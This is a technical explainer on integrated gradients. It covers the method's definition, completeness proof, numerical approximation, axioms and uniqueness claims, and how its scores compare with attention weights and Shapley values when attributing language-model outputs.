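# Integrated gradients: how the attribution method works, where it fails, and whether its scores add to attention weights in the study of language models

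## What does it mean to attribute a network's output to its inputs?

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a neural network. It assigns each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, a number for how much that part raised or lowered the network's output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and applied it to image recognition, the grading of diabetic eye disease, question classification, machine translation and chemistry. Researchers also use IG to study language models. Attention weights are another candidate for measuring each word's influence on these models' output, and they take less extra computation because the models already calculate them when processing text.

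### Networks, scores and gradients

A trained neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), puts it through layers of multiplication and addition with simple nonlinear steps in between, and returns one or more scores. A common nonlinear step is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For an image, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the output might be a score for the label "fireboat".

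The gradient of a score is a list with one entry per input number. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If raising x₃ by 0.001 raises the score by 0.002, the gradient's third entry is about 2. The software that trains networks already computes gradients and can produce the entries for all the inputs in a single backward pass, so gradients are a convenient starting point for explanations.

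A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding, in a learned table. Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens and uses vectors of 7,168 numbers, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* model card. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore enters the model as roughly seven million numbers. Gradient methods for text operate on these embeddings because a word like "cat" can't be changed by a thousandth, while the numbers in its embedding can. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that analysts then usually combine the results for each embedding into a single token score.

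At its output, the model produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A logit is an unnormalised score, and the higher a token's logit, the more likely the model makes that token to come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. Anyone attributing the output to the inputs has to choose which of these numbers to explain. The choice matters because a token's probability can change much less than its logit. When the probability p is 0.999, a small change in the logit moves p by only p(1 − p), or about a thousandth, of that change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, takes the logit as the quantity to explain wherever a model chooses among several classes.

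*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, from which most language models descend. A transformer keeps one vector per token position and updates it layer by layer. In an attention layer, learned matrices turn each position's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at every position it can use, and divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in a key. Softmax then turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel with different matrices. The original model's encoder had six layers of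 eight heads, so it computed 6 × 8 × 20 × 20 = 19,200 attention weights for a 20-token sentence.

### Contribution compared with what?

An attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, that measure how much each feature contributed to a chosen output. Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution for an input x relative to a baseline x′, a reference input that represents the absence of signal. They justify using a baseline by pointing out that people assign blame by comparison. Someone who blames a late train for a missed meeting is comparing that day with one on which the train ran on time. For an image network, the natural baseline is a black picture. For text, they recommend an embedding of all zeros, although no word has that embedding.

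Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a linear model to distinguish how much an input contributes to the output from how sensitive the output is to that input. The model predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments as C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. Its gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra euro adds far more capital in the second investment. But if the investor puts 100,000 euros into the first and 1,000 into the second, the final capital is 115,000 euros, of which 105,000 comes from the first. Both results are correct. The investor can use the gradient to decide where to put the next euro and the contributions to see where the capital came from. Ancona and colleagues call methods "local" if they measure the response to tiny changes and "global" if they measure an effect relative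 to a baseline.

The figure of 105,000 depends on a comparison with investing nothing. If the investor would have put 100,000 euros into the first investment anyway, that becomes the baseline. The first investment then contributes nothing and the second contributes 10,000, even though the model and the input are the same. Sarpong and Commey find a baseline, explicit or hidden, in every additive attribution method, that is, every method that splits a prediction into one contribution per feature. Besides zeros, researchers use the average input, samples from the training data, or, for images, a blurred copy of the input.

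In a linear model, the only difficulty is choosing the baseline. Each feature contributes its coefficient times its change from the baseline, and the contributions add up exactly to the change in output. Networks are harder because their inputs interact. Let f = x₁·x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), so the output rises by 1. Setting either input back to zero removes the whole rise, so removing each feature alone credits each with 1, for a total of 2. Switching on each feature alone from the baseline credits each with 0. An even split looks fair here because the two inputs play the same role, but most functions lack this symmetry, so a method needs a rule for dividing the credit.

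Different rules give noticeably different results. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means both rank the features in the same order. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading attributions as causal effects in the outside world. Suppose a network that detects pneumonia in X-rays gives a high score to a hospital's label in the corner of the image. The score reflects the network's use of the label and is not evidence that labels cause pneumonia.

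### The first shortcut: the gradient at the input

Practitioners routinely multiply each of a linear model's coefficients by the feature's value to see what drove a prediction. The gradient is a network's closest equivalent to these coefficients, so multiplying it by the input is an obvious first attempt at attribution. This method, called gradient × input, requires one backward pass and gives exact attributions for a linear function if the baseline is zero.

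Sundararajan and colleagues show how it breaks with a network of one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has only one input. If x goes from a baseline of 0 to 2, the output goes from f(0) = 1 − ReLU(1) = 0 to f(2) = 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1, and that input should get all the credit for the change. But f rises with slope 1 only until x reaches 1, and it is flat from there on. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, and gradient × input gives the input a score of 2 × 0 = 0.

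The gradient correctly describes small changes near x = 2, where nudging the input does not change the output. It fails as a measure of contribution because the function rises earlier, between 0 and 1. This problem is usually called saturation. Integrated gradients deals with it by adding up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input, which includes the stretch where the function rises.

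Transformers also have flat regions, many of them inside the attention calculation. Vaswani and colleagues suspected in 2017 that large dot products push the softmax into regions with "extremely small gradients", so they divided by the square root of the key length. This scaling reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If s is the attention weight on a token and a is the token's score before the softmax, the derivative of s with respect to a is s(1 − s). At a weight of 0.99 that is about 0.01, so small changes in the score barely change the weight, even if the answer depends entirely on the head attending to that token.

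*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that the gradient can also shrink when opposing effects cancel. Raising one token's attention score increases its weight and lowers all the others. If the other positions carry much the same information, the gains and losses nearly cancel, so the gradient on the score is close to zero even though the output is sensitive to the weight itself. The token's own gradient need not vanish, because gradients still reach the input through the values that the head sums, but it can omit most of the token's effect on the attention weights. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), other work from the same year identifies the saturated softmax as a major reason gradient-based attribution fails in language models, and proposes softening the softmax during the backward pass.

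### The second shortcut: attention weights

Attention weights are tempting to use for attribution because the model already computes them and they look like importance scores. In the paper that introduced the transformer, Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention could make models more interpretable, and noted that many heads behaved in ways related to the grammar and meaning of the sentence.

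In their 2017 paper on integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues objected to relying on attention weights alone. They considered the translation systems of the time, which combined attention with an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text token by token and carries a memory forward. In such a system, an input token can influence an output token through the memory cell, the recurrent state, or attention. An analyst who looks only at the attention weights misses the first two routes.

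Transformers have no recurrence, but information can still bypass attention. Each layer adds its output to the vector already at a position, so a token's information can reach later layers at that position without passing through attention. Between attention layers, feed-forward blocks transform each position's vector separately. As Ferrando and colleagues point out, an attention weight also doesn't reflect the size of the vector it multiplies, and a large weight on a tiny vector contributes little. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of university course notes on attribution, explains that after a few layers, the vector at a given position mixes information from many tokens. A high weight on that position in layer 20 therefore need not mean that the token originally there was important.

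Recurrence has since returned, so the original form of the objection applies again. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) notes that language models increasingly combine recurrent layers with occasional full-attention layers. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* counts 69 recurrent layers among the 93 in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in November 2026. These recurrent layers have a fixed-size memory and compute no softmax attention weights for an analyst to read.

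In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave a smaller hybrid model, Qwen3.5-9B, a dictionary of eight word pairs and asked for the partner of one word. At the attention layer where the lookup first succeeds, 0.83 of the attention from the final position went to the right entry. This attention depended on the three recurrent layers just before it. When the researchers set the output of those layers to zero, that share fell to 0.06, yet the model still answered every prompt correctly because later attention layers recovered the answer. Low attention in one layer therefore did not show that the entry had stopped mattering.

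In a second test, Zeng and colleagues left the recurrent layers running but replaced their output at the final position with the output from a prompt that asked about a different word. The model then gave that other word's partner in 99% of cases. The attention weights also moved to the other word's entry, so they did show which entry the model was looking up. They could not show how the question had directed the lookup there, because that information had come through the recurrent layers. The task is artificial and covers only retrieval, but it shows that one part of the input can influence the answer largely through a route that the attention weights don't capture.

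Attention weights also differ from attributions in that they do not depend on which output is being explained. The forward pass produces the same weights whether the analyst is studying the logit for "Paris" or the logit for "Rome", while an attribution is computed for one chosen output. Attention weights are also never negative, so they cannot show that a token counted against the prediction. Methods like integrated gradients can give a token a positive or negative score.

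Attention weights are an incomplete measure of contribution, but they can still be good predictors and may already contain most of the information that a more careful measure would add. There are therefore two separate questions about integrated gradients. The first is whether it is a sound measure of contribution, given that someone has to choose the baseline, the path and the rule for sharing credit. The second is whether its scores add information to the attention weights, for example when both are inputs to a second model used to detect false answers. Sound scores could be redundant in that model if they ranked tokens mostly as attention does, while flawed scores could still improve its predictions.

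## How are integrated gradients defined and computed?

Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's change from the baseline by that feature's average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues write the score of feature i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the network, reduced to the one output under study, such as the logit for "Paris". The input is x, the baseline is x′, and xᵢ and x′ᵢ are their values for feature i. As α rises from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. If the baseline is a black image, the points on this line are copies of the input image that grow brighter as α rises. The fraction inside the integral is the i-th entry of the gradient at one of these points. The integral averages these entries along the line, because the interval from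 α = 0 to α = 1 has length 1.

The factor in front, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is the feature's displacement. Multiplying by it turns a rate of change into an amount of change, in the same units as the output. A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline therefore scores zero. Captum, an open-source library for explaining PyTorch models, has an *Integrated Gradients* tool with a setting that leaves the displacement out. The score is then an average sensitivity, which belongs with the "local" measures that Ancona and colleagues distinguished from contributions.

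The formula works where gradient × input failed, on f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Between x = 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so IG gives 2 × 1/2 = 1, the whole rise in the output. IG also divides credit between inputs that interact. In the earlier example f = x₁·x₂, the gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and averages 1/2. The gradient with respect to x₂ has the same average, so each input receives half of the rise.

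### Why the scores add up

The scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. It is one of several axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues use to justify the method, and it follows from two standard results of calculus.

Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at position α on the line. Then g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). As α grows, each input i moves at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The chain rule says that the slope of g is the sum, over all inputs, of the output's sensitivity to that input times the rate at which the input moves:

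g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). On the right, the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, and each of those is one feature's IG score. Therefore

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The proof needs the gradient to exist almost everywhere along the line. A ReLU has no gradient at its corner at zero, but a line that crosses the corner at a single point still meets this condition, because a point has no length. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives an example where the condition fails, using F = max(x₁, x₂) and the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The two inputs are equal along the whole path, so the partial derivatives exist nowhere on it and IG is undefined, even though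 F has a gradient almost everywhere else in the plane. Software still returns scores because it applies a fixed convention for the gradient at such points.

### A worked example

For example, the function F = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 2 at the input (1, 2). Points on the straight line between them are (α, 2α), with α going from 0 to 1, so F = ReLU(3α − 1) on the line. F stays at 0 until α reaches 1/3 and then rises steadily to 2.

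On the first third of the path both entries of the gradient are 0, and on the remaining two thirds both are 1. The average gradient is therefore 2/3 for each input. Multiplying by the displacements gives

- x₁: 1 × 2/3 = 2/3
- x₂: 2 × 2/3 = 4/3

These sum to 2, the change in the output. Gradient × input uses only the gradient at (1, 2), which is (1, 1), and gives scores of 1 and 2. These scores sum to 3 because the method treats the output as though it had been rising over the whole path. Gradient × input therefore overestimates the change here, whereas it underestimated the change in the earlier one-input example.

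### From the integral to a sum

For a real network nobody can usually solve the integral by hand, so programs approximate it with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into m equal steps and take the gradient at the end of each one:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, breaks the calculation into stages. With the check that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend as a last step, the procedure is:

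1. Interpolate: create m inputs at equal intervals along the line from the baseline to the input.
2. Run these inputs through the network in batches, forward to compute the output and backward to compute the gradient.
3. Average the gradients, separately for each feature.
4. Multiply each feature's average by its displacement.
5. Add up the scores and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). If the gap is too large, increase m and repeat.

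The last step requires the signed scores. TensorFlow's tutorial takes their absolute values before drawing its heat maps, and the absolute values no longer sum to the change in output.

For the two-input ReLU example, where the exact scores are 2/3 and 4/3, the sum gives these results:

| Steps (m) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
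| 4 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 12.5% |
| 20 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 5% |
| 50 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 2.04 | 2% |
| Exact | 0.667 | 1.333 | 2 | 0 |

With one step, the sum contains only the gradient at the input, so the result equals gradient × input. With four steps, the points are α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Three of the four are on the rising part, so the sum is computed as if the output rose for 3/4 of the path instead of 2/3.

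Adding a step can increase the error. Three steps give exactly 2 here if the software sets the gradient at the corner to zero, as it usually does, but four steps give a less accurate answer. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found the same effect in image classifiers, where 5 points could give a very accurate result and 4 or 6 a very poor one. When they measured how many steps a network needs, they therefore counted a number as enough only if the result stayed accurate when they added up to five more.

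### How many steps, and at what cost?

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for their translation system because that network was highly nonlinear. According to TensorFlow's tutorial, an accurate result can take thousands of steps.

Later measurements also vary widely, so a step count that works for one model is weak evidence that it will work for another. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, computed IG for about 40,000 photographs that the image classifier InceptionV3 labels correctly. The average gap between the total score and the true change in output was 71% of that change at 16 steps, 37% at 32, 17% at 64 and 6.6% at 128, which is still above the 5% standard. By contrast, *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network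 Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which uses numerical integration to divide an image model's output among 16,384 paths through the network, reports a gap below 1% at 8 steps.

Each step requires one forward and one backward pass, so 50 steps take about 50 times as much computation as gradient × input. The number of passes does not depend on the number of features. Sundararajan and colleagues contrast this with methods that switch features on one at a time. For an image of 100 × 100 pixels, a single ordering of the pixels would take 10,000 calls to the network. The steps in integrated gradients are independent, so a program can process many at once if memory allows. Captum puts all of them in one batch unless the user sets a limit.

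The computation required grows in proportion to the number of outputs being explained. Computing separate scores for each token of a 200-token answer, at 50 steps per token, takes 10,000 forward and backward passes.

Averaging over several baselines requires even more computation. In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) used gradient attribution to trace a language model's uncertainty about a multiple-choice answer to the words of the question. For one question, they ran IG against each of 128 reference prompts, with 512 points for most and 2,048 for five that needed more. The final calculation took 73,216 gradient evaluations on a model of only 3 billion parameters.

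### Better ways to place the points

The trapezoidal rule can improve accuracy without adding steps by averaging the gradients at the two ends of each step instead of using only the far end. In the ReLU example, it reduces the total from 2.25 to 1.875 at 4 steps, from 2.1 to 2.025 at 20, and from 2.04 to 2.01 at 50. This cuts the error by at least half in each case and requires one extra gradient.

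Sotoudeh and Thakur could test the rule on real networks because they had found a way to compute IG exactly. A network made of ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear. Their algorithm finds every point where the line crosses from one piece to the next, takes one gradient inside each piece, and weights it by the length of the line inside that piece. The ReLU example has two pieces, while the largest of their three classifiers of small photographs needed about 14,000 gradients per image. To come within 5% of the exact scores on the three networks, the sum over step ends needed an average of 139, 148 and 278 steps, and the trapezoidal rule needed 92, 92 and 223. These averages leave out images that required more than 1,000 steps. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend the trapezoidal rule, although it did worse on some images. Their exact method does not extend to transformers, because attention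 and the usual normalisation layers are not piecewise linear.

Captum defaults to 50 steps with Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which sets both the positions and weights of the points. With m points, this rule integrates any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. For f = x₁·x₂, the gradient along the line is α, a polynomial of degree 1, so a single point at the midpoint gives the exact score of 1/2.

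Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) exploited this property by building networks for graph data entirely from polynomial operations (*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*). ("Aumann–Shapley" is economists' name for IG's formula, which they used for sharing costs.) Each of the network's four blocks can at most double the degree, so the output has degree at most 16 and its gradient at most 15. Eight points are therefore enough, and in the experiments they reduced the gap to rounding error.

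The guarantee does not hold for ReLUs or for the softmax in attention. In the two-input ReLU example, a four-point Gauss–Legendre rule has its second point at α = 0.330, just before the corner at 0.333, and gives a total of 1.5, which is less accurate than either of the simpler rules at four steps. The rule suits functions that change smoothly, and a network may not do so along a given line.

Another approach is to space the points unevenly. Swain and Singhi used 200 images to estimate how fast InceptionV3's gradients change at each position on the line, then placed more points where they change fastest. With a black baseline, this is near α = 0.1, where the picture becomes bright enough for the network to recognise. The average gap fell from 71% to 40% at 16 steps, but only from 6.6% to 6.5% at 128. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also reports that uneven spacing has only a minor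 effect on ordinary IG, though it helps a variant that concentrates on the part of the path where the model reaches its decision. Uneven spacing seems worthwhile mainly when a user can run only a few steps.

### Reading the sum check

With the exact integral, the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), so any gap between the two comes from an error in the calculation. For smooth functions, Feng and colleagues prove that the gap equals the error in the numerical integral of g′, the slope of the output along the line. The usual cause is too few steps, in which case the gap shrinks as m grows. If it doesn't shrink, the cause may be a bug, such as computing scores for one output and checking them against another, or too little numerical precision. Achara and colleagues found that one calculation on Llama-2-7B returned infinite or undefined values in one 16-bit number format and ordinary values in another.

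Scores that fail the check can still rank tokens consistently. Achara and colleagues first tried a method that needs less computation and samples points on the line at random. On four artificial medical questions, with a baseline of zero embeddings, the token rankings from smaller and larger samples had a median correlation of 0.98. Yet the sum of the scores differed from the change in the model's uncertainty by a median of 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement between two approximate runs does not prove that the ranking is right, and the sizes of the scores were unreliable, which matters for anyone who wants to feed the scores, not just their order, into a second model.

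The gap can be small even when individual scores are wrong, because positive and negative errors cancel when the scores are added. Swain and Singhi point out that the gap is only a lower bound on the total error. For example, let F = ReLU(3x₁ − 1) − ReLU(3x₂ − 1), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The exact scores are 2 and −2, and the output does not change. Approximating the integral with four steps gives 2.25 and −2.25, and a single step gives 3 and −3. Both pairs sum to zero, so the gap is zero despite the errors.

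The problem also occurs in image classifiers. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested three, raising the number of steps until the scores added up to approximately the right total, as Sundararajan and colleagues advise. The scores still differed from the exact values by 25%, 24% and 45% on average. A more direct test is to increase the number of steps and see whether the individual scores change. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* uses a 512-step calculation as the reference for this test. At 64 steps, the top-ranked contributions overlapped with the reference by more than 0.9 on the vast majority of images.

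Even exact scores that pass the completeness check are only one of many ways to divide the same total. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) note in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that integrating gradients along any path from the baseline to the input satisfies completeness. In the first ReLU example, raising x₁ to its final value before changing x₂ gives scores of 0 and 2 for x₁ and x₂. Raising x₂ first gives 1 and 1. Both pairs sum to 2, as do IG's scores of 2/3 and 4/3, so passing the check is not a reason to prefer IG's straight-line path.

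The scores can also add up to the wrong difference. Achara and colleagues wanted to explain how a test result in a medical question affected the model's uncertainty, so they used the same question without the result as the baseline. IG requires both prompts to have the same number of tokens, so they padded and realigned the shorter one. In one case, adding the test result lowered the uncertainty by 0.479 when the model processed both prompts normally, but raised it by 0.003 relative to the realigned baseline. The IG scores summed to within about 0.00001 of this second figure, so they passed the check even though the real change was in the opposite direction. Running the baseline prompt through the model before and after realignment reveals the shift without computing any attributions.

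## Which axioms does the method satisfy, and do they single it out?

Completeness does not single out IG's straight line, so Sundararajan and colleagues justified that choice of path with a longer list of axioms, or properties that any attribution method ought to have. They used axioms because they doubted that experiments could tell a good method from a bad one, since a bad result could come from an altered image, the network or the attribution method. One common test scrambles the pixels that a method ranks highest and measures how far the network's score falls, but the score might fall only because the scrambled picture is unlike anything in the training data. Another test checks whether the credit lies inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, but a network can legitimately use the background, such as the leaf under a butterfly.

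"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) claimed that IG satisfies the axioms and is the only method of its kind that does. The first claim has held up with small corrections. The uniqueness claim was wrong as stated, and later papers fixed it by adding axioms.

### Six requirements

| Axiom | Requirement | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature's score is not 0 | 1 − ReLU(1 − x), from 0 to 2: x must not score 0 |
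| Implementation invariance | Networks with the same output for every input get the same scores | ReLU(x) and x + ReLU(−x) must give x the same score |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output scores 0 | x₁², as a function of x₁ and x₂: x₂ must score 0 |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of networks are the weighted sum of their scores | If x₁x₂ gives (1/2, 1/2) and x₁ gives (1, 0), then 2x₁x₂ + 3x₁ must give (4, 1) |
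| Completeness | The scores sum to the change in the output | x₁x₂, from (0, 0) to (1, 1): the scores must sum to 1 |
| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores | (x₁ + x₂)², from (0, 0) to (1, 1): the scores must be equal |

IG satisfies dummy because a feature that never affects the output has a gradient of zero at every point on the path. It satisfies linearity because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, and the same is true of integrals. Implementation invariance holds because IG uses only the function's gradients, which are the same for any two networks that compute the same function. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, as shown earlier. Symmetry holds because two features with the same baseline value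 and the same input value are equal at every point on the straight line. If swapping them never changes the function's output, the gradients with respect to each are also equal along the line, so their scores match.

Sensitivity follows from completeness and the fact that unchanged features score zero. If only one feature changes, it must receive the whole change in the output. The 2017 paper derived sensitivity from completeness alone, but Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this does not work for attribution methods in general. A method that always gave the whole change to the first feature would satisfy completeness but give the second feature nothing, even when only the second had changed.

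Sensitivity is also weaker than its name suggests, because IG can give a score of zero to a feature that the model depends on. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, even if the network relies on that pixel being black. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) therefore overstates the axiom when it describes it as ensuring a nonzero score for every feature that the model depends on.

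### Same function, different scores

Gradient × input fails sensitivity where the function is flat. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoid this problem by using finite changes instead of slopes at a point. DeepLIFT compares each unit at the input and at the baseline, and passes credit backward using the ratio of the change in the unit's output to the change in its input. LRP starts from the output score and divides it, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit contributed.

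Sundararajan and colleagues show that both methods break implementation invariance, using these two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks always give the same output. If x₁ is at least 1, the first term in each reduces to x₁ − 1. If x₁ is less than 1, the quantity inside the outer ReLU is zero or negative in both networks, so both return 0. The output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1).

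Both networks equal ReLU(2α − 1) on the straight line (3α, α). Their gradient is (0, 0) on the first half of the line and (1, −1) on the second half, so for both networks IG gives the first input 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and the second input 1 × (−1/2) = −0.5.

In f, the outer ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1, while its output goes from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT therefore passes back half of each feature's effect, which gives scores of 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂. In g, the constant 1 is subtracted inside the ReLU for x₁. That ReLU's input rises by 3 and its output rises by 2, so x₁ gets 3 × 2/3 = 2. The outer ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 1, so x₂ gets the full −1. The simplest form of LRP, which gives no credit to constants, produces the same scores as DeepLIFT for both f and g.

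The difference arises because the chain rule holds for gradients, however the network divides the calculation into steps. It may not hold for finite ratios when several features enter the same unit. In f, the effect of subtracting 1 is split between both features, while in g it is attributed only to x₁.

Two methods for image networks, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, also fail on the network f. For a fixed x₁ above 1, the output falls steadily as x₂ rises from 0 to x₁ − 1, yet both methods always give x₂ a score of zero.

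The argument for implementation invariance is that training from different starting points can produce different parameters for the same function, and this difference should not change the explanation. Because IG satisfies this axiom, it cannot distinguish networks that compute the same function in different ways. It is therefore suited to studying how the output depends on the input, but not how the network computes that output.

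### From cost sharing to attribution

IG's formula comes from the economic problem of dividing the cost of a shared service among its users when the total depends on all their demands. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 theory concerned games with so many players that no single one matters. According to *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004), Billera, Heath and Raanan later turned this theory into a pricing rule. Under the rule, all demands grow in proportion from zero to their actual levels, and each user pays, per unit of their own demand, its average marginal cost along the way. The rule is IG when the network replaces the cost function and the baseline is zero.

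*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011), published six years before the IG paper, extended the approach to changes between any two states. In one example, a firm's spending is the amount it buys times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the partial derivative at the end gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which sum to 130.5. The Aumann–Shapley formula gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which sum to 86.

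The same paper defines a wider class, called path methods, in which any path from the starting state to the final one can replace the straight line. Each variable receives the change in output that its own movement along the path produces. Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004) proves directly that additive cost-sharing methods are sums of path methods. As Lundstrom and colleagues state the theorem, every cost-sharing method that satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy is an average over paths along which no demand decreases.

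That still leaves a choice of path. In *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, Friedman and Moulin (1995) examined which further axioms could settle it. Among methods that satisfy additivity and dummy, Aumann–Shapley pricing is the only one that does not depend on the units of measurement and charges the average cost per unit when the goods are interchangeable. Replacing the average-cost requirement with the rule that a user's bill must never fall when that user demands more yields a family of methods based on the order in which users arrive. No method has all three properties. Economists therefore already knew that Aumann–Shapley pricing, and so IG, lacks a property that the arrival-order methods have.

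### The Shapley value as a rival

The best-known member of this other family is the Shapley–Shubik method, usually called the Shapley value in machine learning. It switches the features from baseline to input one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in the model's output, and averages the results over all possible orders. It satisfies all six axioms in the table.

Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG with the Shapley method on min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). IG follows the straight line (α, 3α), where the minimum is always x₁, so its scores are (1, 0). The Shapley method switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over both orders. The first switch has no effect because the other feature is still 0, so the second feature gets the whole increase, and the average is (1/2, 1/2). They call a preference for either answer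 "somewhat subjective".

A small change in the input can make IG scores jump. With x₂ fixed at 3, raising x₁ to 2.9 raises its IG score to 2.9. At x₁ = 3.1, x₂ is the smaller feature along the whole line, so the IG scores become (0, 3). Between these two inputs, the Shapley score of x₁ rises only from 1.45 to 1.5. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that such jumps can occur in networks with ReLU or max functions, but not if the network's gradient changes at a limited rate.

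Shapley does worse than IG on the earlier example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) from (0, 0) to (1, 2). The output depends only on the sum of the inputs, so if they were dollars in a joint fund, it would be natural to credit every dollar equally. IG does this, attributing 2/3 to x₁ and 4/3 to x₂. Shapley attributes 1/2 to x₁ and 3/2 to x₂, which gives more credit per dollar to x₂.

Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two methods agree exactly when the function is a sum in which each term either depends on only one variable or is a product in which no variable has a power above 1. The spending example has this form, so averaging over its six orders also gives 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1. The minimum and the ReLU example do not, and neither do neural networks in general. The 2017 case against Shapley was therefore practical. The number of orders is enormous, and switching features one at a time creates mixtures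 of input and baseline that may be unlike anything in the training data.

### The 2017 argument for uniqueness

The 2017 argument has two steps:

1. Path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness.
2. IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

For step 1, Sundararajan and colleagues cited Friedman's theorem and argued that attribution is mathematically the same as cost sharing with the baseline at zero. In 2011, Sun and Sundararajan had written only that they "suspect" a similar result holds for attribution.

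Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem does not apply to neural networks. Friedman assumes that cost functions are smooth and never fall when demand rises, and that cost shares are never negative. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative. Without these restrictions, paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms.

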